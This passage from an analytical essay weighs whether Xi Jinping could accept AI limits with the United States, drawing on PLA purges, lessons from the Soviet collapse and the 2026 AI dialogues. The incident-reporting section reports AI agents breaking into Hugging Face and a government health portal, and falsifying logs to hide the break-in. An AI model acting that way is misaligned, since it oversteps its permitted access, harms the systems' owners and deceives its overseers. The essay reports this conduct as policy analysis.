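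Xi has already made a large military cut of his own. At a parade in September 2015, he announced that the PLA would lose 300,000 of its 2.3 million members. He then abolished the four general departments that had run the PLA, including its general staff, and replaced them with fifteen smaller bodies that reported to the Central Military Commission. No Chinese military staff now has the independence that the Soviet General Staff had under Gorbachev.

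Officers did not publicly challenge Xi's troop cut, but veterans demonstrated outside the Defence Ministry in October 2016 to demand better benefits, and in 2018 the government created a ministry to look after them. Like Deng's larger cut in 1985, this one involved no treaty, no inspectors and no gain for a rival, so it shows only that Xi can impose a loss on his army when he can present it as modernisation.

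### Strength or distrust

The party chose six officers to serve on the commission under Xi in October 2022. By the end of January 2026 it had removed three of them and was investigating two more.

| Officer | Post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from March 2023 | Lost his posts in October 2023; the party expelled him in June 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspended in November 2024; the party expelled him in October 2025 |
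| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Became vice-chairman in October 2025 |

The official charges were mostly about corruption. The removals began in 2023 in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles and buys a lot of expensive equipment. The army's newspaper also made a political charge against Zhang Youxia and Liu, that they had damaged the chairman responsibility system.

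Many analysts see the removals as proof of Xi's strength. Zhang Youxia had fought in the border war with Vietnam, his father had served with Xi's father in the civil war, and Xi had kept him in office past the usual retirement age. Zhang was probably the officer most able to rally others, yet he was removed without visible resistance. On this reading, Xi is what Svolik calls an established autocrat.

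Others think Xi distrusts his own army. He had appointed or promoted all the officers he removed, and he had been running an anti-corruption campaign for more than a decade. Either he was a poor judge of people and had promoted corrupt or disloyal officers, or he was removing loyal and experienced ones out of suspicion.

Both readings can be true, because Xi could have the power to remove opponents without being able to recognise them. Gorbachev dismissed Sokolov easily but misjudged Yazov, who turned on him once his own post was in danger. A leader who removes most of his high command gives many other officers reason to fear they will be next, though Xi's officers would find it much harder to plot together than Gorbachev's ministers did.

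The purges probably both help and hinder an agreement on AI. They leave fewer senior officers with the standing to oppose Xi openly. But frightened officers may also keep quiet about how a limit would hurt the army, and later hide any failure to carry it out. Both points are inferences, since no Chinese officer is known to have objected to an AI agreement, and Xi has not asked the army to accept one that would hurt it.

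### What the party teaches about the Soviet collapse

Xi spoke about the end of the Soviet Union within weeks of taking power. In December 2012 he told officials in Guangdong province that Soviet communists had lost their ideals and convictions, according to extracts that the Chinese journalist Gao Yu made public the following month. He said that separating the army from the party had left the party disarmed, and that when Gorbachev dissolved it, nobody had been "man enough" to resist. The government never published the speech, but in 2019 *Qiushi*, the party's main journal, printed a January 2013 speech in which Xi made a similar argument. He said that the Soviet party had repudiated its own history, that its organisations had almost stopped working, and that it no longer led the army.

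This version leaves out the August coup. The State Committee did resist, and Gorbachev banned party activity in the armed forces only after the coup had failed. Xi may have meant that nobody resisted afterward, when the party was breaking up, which is closer to the truth.

Xi blames the Soviet collapse on lost belief and an army that would not defend the party, and he gives little prominence to arms concessions. The practical lesson he draws is about political control. The Chinese army's newspapers have long campaigned against "nationalising" the armed forces, meaning any reform that would make them answer to the state instead of the party. An AI treaty would not conflict with that lesson as long as the party negotiated it and the chairman of the Central Military Commission enforced it.

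Two other lessons bear more directly on AI, one favouring limits and the other discouraging them. In his 2008 book on how the Chinese party studied the Soviet collapse, David Shambaugh found that its researchers blamed, among other things, an economy distorted by military spending. A leader could cite this in favour of limiting an expensive race. But the party also teaches that Gorbachev trusted the West and lost his country. A Chinese leader who admitted foreign inspectors to the country's data centres would invite comparison with him. Xi has spent years warning officials against another Gorbachev, which should protect him from the comparison but would also make it embarrassing if anyone drew it.

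### From nuclear launches to an incident channel

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was only a statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. Xi also gave up little by agreeing, since he presumably didn't want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without his approval.

Most of China's other proposals have been about international institutions. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have a larger say. The next month China signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. In July 2025 it published an action plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. These steps gave Beijing a bigger role in setting rules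 but did not require it to stop doing anything.

China's record on military AI is less consistent. In 2021 it told a United Nations arms control conference that weapons should stay under human control and that countries should not use AI to seek absolute military superiority. In September 2024 it declined to endorse principles on military AI that about sixty governments had accepted in Seoul. More recently, China and the Netherlands jointly supported stronger multilateral rules for military uses of AI, with a role for the United Nations, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad, which cites the South China Morning Post.

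Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced the first standing arrangement on AI with the United States. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides would hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, that would meet by November. China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the dialogue was based on respect, fairness and reciprocity and again asked for a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

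Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Bessent is right, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

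The Chinese account is more cautious. According to Xinhua's report on the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the report does not mention the armed forces. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits. Zhang (2026), in a report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, writes that when the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump replied that they had not discussed definitions. It is therefore safer to treat the military understanding as an American description of a conversation than as a Chinese commitment.

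*Trump Says the Two Sides Agree on AI Regulation*, a United Daily News report, lists party officials, economic ministers and diplomats as Xi's companions at the meeting, but no military officers. It names no officers on the American side either. Gorbachev's exclusion of Akhromeyev in April 1987 gave Soviet officers a lasting grievance, but the parallel is weak so far because Xi commands the army himself, the meeting was mainly about trade and Taiwan, and he gave up no weapons there.

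### The November round

Washington described the November session as the first AI talks between the two governments, but China counts from September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported that the teams held AI talks that month alongside their trade negotiations. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, adds that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the September session and that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next one.

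Bessent had said on 10 November that he wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to keep human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, listed three practical goals for the two countries: agreeing on how to classify AI risks, deciding which incidents to report and how quickly, and giving more countries a voice. The account also called for consequences for a side that failed to report.

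Neither government appears to have published an account of the 27 November session by early December, so it remains unconfirmed. It may have been held quietly or delayed. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but a summit conversation cannot replace a working session on what counts as an incident.

The purges evidently did not stop the PLA from negotiating with its main rival, the United States. Defence officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two armed forces were also working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but disagreements within the American administration had slowed it.

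### Four possible limits

The table compares four further commitments Xi could make. Only the incident channel is close to agreement. The entries are inferences from the talks so far and from the earlier cases.

| Commitment | Who would lose | Existing asset surrendered | Visibility at home | Room for evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Firms and officials with accidents to hide | None | Low | High, because they can stay silent |
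| Limits on military uses | Officers and developers who want faster decisions | None, unless the army withdraws systems already in service | Low | High, because approval can become a formality |
| Inspected caps on training | Large AI firms, provinces with data centres, perhaps the army | Free use of chips already bought | High, because foreigners would inspect sites | Moderate, through hidden or foreign computing power |
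| Pause | The same groups, plus investors and researchers | None, but work in progress stops | Very high | Moderate to high, depending on inspection |

It matters whether a limit takes away an existing asset, because people resent a known loss more easily than a forgone gain. Soviet officers could name the Oka missile, count how many they had and identify the units that would lose it. Trump made the same point about nuclear weapons on his flight home from China. According to United Daily News, he told a reporter that Xi agreed with the idea of limiting them, but that it was very hard for anyone with 4,000 warheads to offer to give up half. Most AI limits, like a nuclear test ban, would instead forbid something that does not yet exist.

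#### Reporting incidents

Before a warning could go through an incident channel, a firm would have to notice that something had gone wrong and report it to its own government. Officials would then decide whether the event was serious enough to tell the other country, and a senior leader might have to approve the message. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large firms to report incidents. He suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in the other country.

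In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If agents like these broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. The investor Stephen Wu asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* how the two sides would define an incident and who would answer at each end.

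The channel would fail if people at any stage withheld information. If firms reported 80 per cent of serious accidents, officials passed on 70 per cent of those reports, and leaders approved 70 per cent of the resulting messages, the other country would hear of only 39 per cent of serious accidents. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the civilian authorities left patients in Beijing's military hospitals out of their figures until a retired army surgeon exposed the omission. The government dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. Chinese leaders have also refused to use existing channels. In February 2023 China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

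Agreeing to the channel would carry very little domestic political risk for Xi, so it would reveal little about his intentions. A leader planning to use AI against a rival would still want to avoid an accidental war. Peaceful and hostile leaders are therefore about equally likely to agree to it, and Xi's agreement would hardly change a rival's estimate of which kind he is.

#### Keeping people in military decisions

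Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that the PLA wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. A rule that slowed those decisions would take away one of the advantages its officers hope to gain. They could argue, as Soviet officers did about tanks, that the rule would hurt their side more than the other. The United States has more recent experience of war, and China may be counting on automation to make up for its own lack of it.

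But such a rule could also appeal to Xi. The party's first principle for the army is that the party commands it, and in practice the chairman does. A system that could launch a major operation by itself would weaken his control as well as increase the risk of war. He could argue that human control protects the chairman's authority, an argument Gorbachev never had for giving up the Oka. This argument would work best for decisions that would reach Xi anyway, such as using nuclear weapons or starting a war, and less well for the thousands of smaller choices officers make in the field.

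Evasion would also be easiest in these smaller choices. Centrum.cz's *An Algorithm Must Not Decide on Life and Death* raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve an operation once or confirm each strike. If software proposed 200 targets an hour and one officer had to approve them all, he would have 18 seconds for each and would be "involved" in every strike while examining almost none of them. An inspector who found the officer at his desk could not tell how carefully he had been working, and the army could change the software after the inspector left.

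*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Until they do, officers have little reason to resist it.

#### Inspected caps on training

A cap on training would limit how much computation a developer could use to create a single AI model. Of the four, it is most like the treaties Gorbachev signed, because it sets a numerical limit and lets foreigners check compliance.

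Suppose a treaty set the cap at 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ a second and reach the cap in about 58 days. A hidden site with a tenth as many chips would need about 580 days, so inspectors could slow a cheat considerably without finding every chip. But if better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every year, a hidden project that started a year later could get the same result in about 290 days. The treaty would have to lower the cap regularly, and each reduction would reopen the political argument.

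Equal caps would fall hardest on the side with more to limit, as they did under the CFE Treaty. In AI that could be the United States, which has more advanced chips. A cap set below the largest American projects but above the largest Chinese ones would restrain American firms first, and Xi could present such a treaty as a Chinese success. American negotiators would see this too, and would probably want a higher cap or some compensation.

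Inspections might worry Chinese officials more than the numerical limit itself. China opposed letting countries use their own intelligence to demand inspections in other countries under the nuclear test ban. Data centres also hold trade secrets, personal data and possibly military work. The army could demand an exemption for its own sites, and firms could then move projects there, much as the Soviet military kept tanks from counting towards the CFE ceilings by assigning them to the navy.

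American policy could also make a cap harder to verify. Foreign sales leave records that can help inspectors estimate how many chips a country has. If China makes more of its own chips, inspectors would have to rely more on Chinese figures. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the H200 chips Nvidia may sell there under licence because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

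A less intrusive step would be to agree on what developers must do before they release a system. Gilad Abiri (2026), in a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposes this as the next topic for the dialogue. Chinese officials already have some procedures for it, because since 2023 China has required providers of public generative AI services that could sway opinion to undergo a security assessment. Such requirements would place few limits on systems that a laboratory builds but does not release.

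#### A pause

A pause would stop the training of more advanced systems, at least for a time. Its supporters in American politics include Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who in November 2026 called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But Trump has rejected anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

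If both sides stopped where they were, the United States would keep its lead. Chinese critics could say that Xi had accepted permanent second place. His best answer would be that a pause also stopped the Americans from extending their lead and gave China time to improve its chips. That answer depends on the treaty not limiting chip production, which Washington might not accept.

A unilateral Chinese pause would be much riskier. Gorbachev's eighteen-month halt to nuclear tests won him little, since the Americans kept testing. A successor who disliked the pause could also end it quickly, because the laboratories, staff and chips would still be in place. A pause would therefore reassure a rival less over the long term than the political damage to the leader at home might suggest.

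### Why Xi might risk less than Gorbachev

Unlike Gorbachev's critics, Xi's have no elected parliament or free press in which to attack him. Censors can remove an article that calls an AI agreement a surrender, and deputies do not form groups like Soyuz. Officers who disliked a concession would struggle to learn how many others agreed.

Xi also faces no equivalent of Boris Yeltsin, who gave Soviet officers another government to obey. China has no elected provincial leaders, and no province has its own armed forces. A Chinese plotter would not face a deadline like the signing of the Union Treaty.

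Unlike the Soviet generals, the people who would lose most from training limits command no troops. Private firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent do much of China's advanced work on AI, and the party has disciplined large technology firms before. In late 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, days before it was due, and the campaign that followed wiped out a large part of the sector's market value. The firms' owners organised no public resistance. Xi can also get technical advice from outside the officer corps, because the army depends partly on civilian researchers for its knowledge of AI.

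### Why restraint could cost Xi more

The party has tied AI closely to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", its phrase for restoring the country to wealth and power. In 2017 the government adopted a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Official military writing treats "intelligentised" warfare as the next stage of war. Zhu Rongji took the blame for Jiang's trade policy in 1999, but Xi has personally endorsed both AI goals and could not easily blame a subordinate for abandoning them.

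The economic argument for restraint is also weaker than it was for Gorbachev. Tanks took factories and engineers away from civilian industry, but AI is expected to make that industry more productive. Provinces compete to build data centres and attract firms, so many civilian officials would share the army's interest in avoiding strict limits. Those officials sit on the Central Committee, which formally chooses the party's leaders.

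American chip controls also make it harder for Xi to accept limits on AI. Since October 2022 Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to tighten the controls again, including on chips that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne. Bessent defended the curbs the day after the meeting, saying American laboratories needed to keep their lead. If Xi accepted a cap on training while these controls remained, his critics could say he had agreed to hold back Chinese AI, as Washington was already trying to do. Experiments on Chinese opinion suggest that American threats make compromise harder to defend.

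American officials seem aware of the problem. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, said in early December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and wanted strategic stability, but he still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Such assurances mean little while the controls tighten. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, describes a related obstacle. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a limit that would settle the contest now.

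Xi's preferred wording would give him some protection. At Shenzhen he spoke of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and a treaty with equal duties for both countries would fit that wording. So would an American concession he could show his colleagues, such as easing the chip controls in return for inspections. Washington would then be supplying a rival with the hardware it was trying to limit, so it would need strong confidence in the inspectors. It would also have to avoid boasting about the deal, because when Zhu's trade offer was published in 1999, his negotiating concession became evidence against him.

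China's lack of open politics may also hide danger from Xi. Gorbachev misjudged his ministers even though he could read hostile speeches and count the votes against him. Xi has more informers but less public evidence, and the officers and officials around him have strong reasons to agree with whatever he proposes. The party is due to hold its next congress in autumn 2027, when it will choose a new Central Committee and Military Commission. Anyone who resented an AI agreement would probably try to influence those appointments before attempting anything as risky as a coup, and outsiders might learn of the effort only when they saw who had been appointed.
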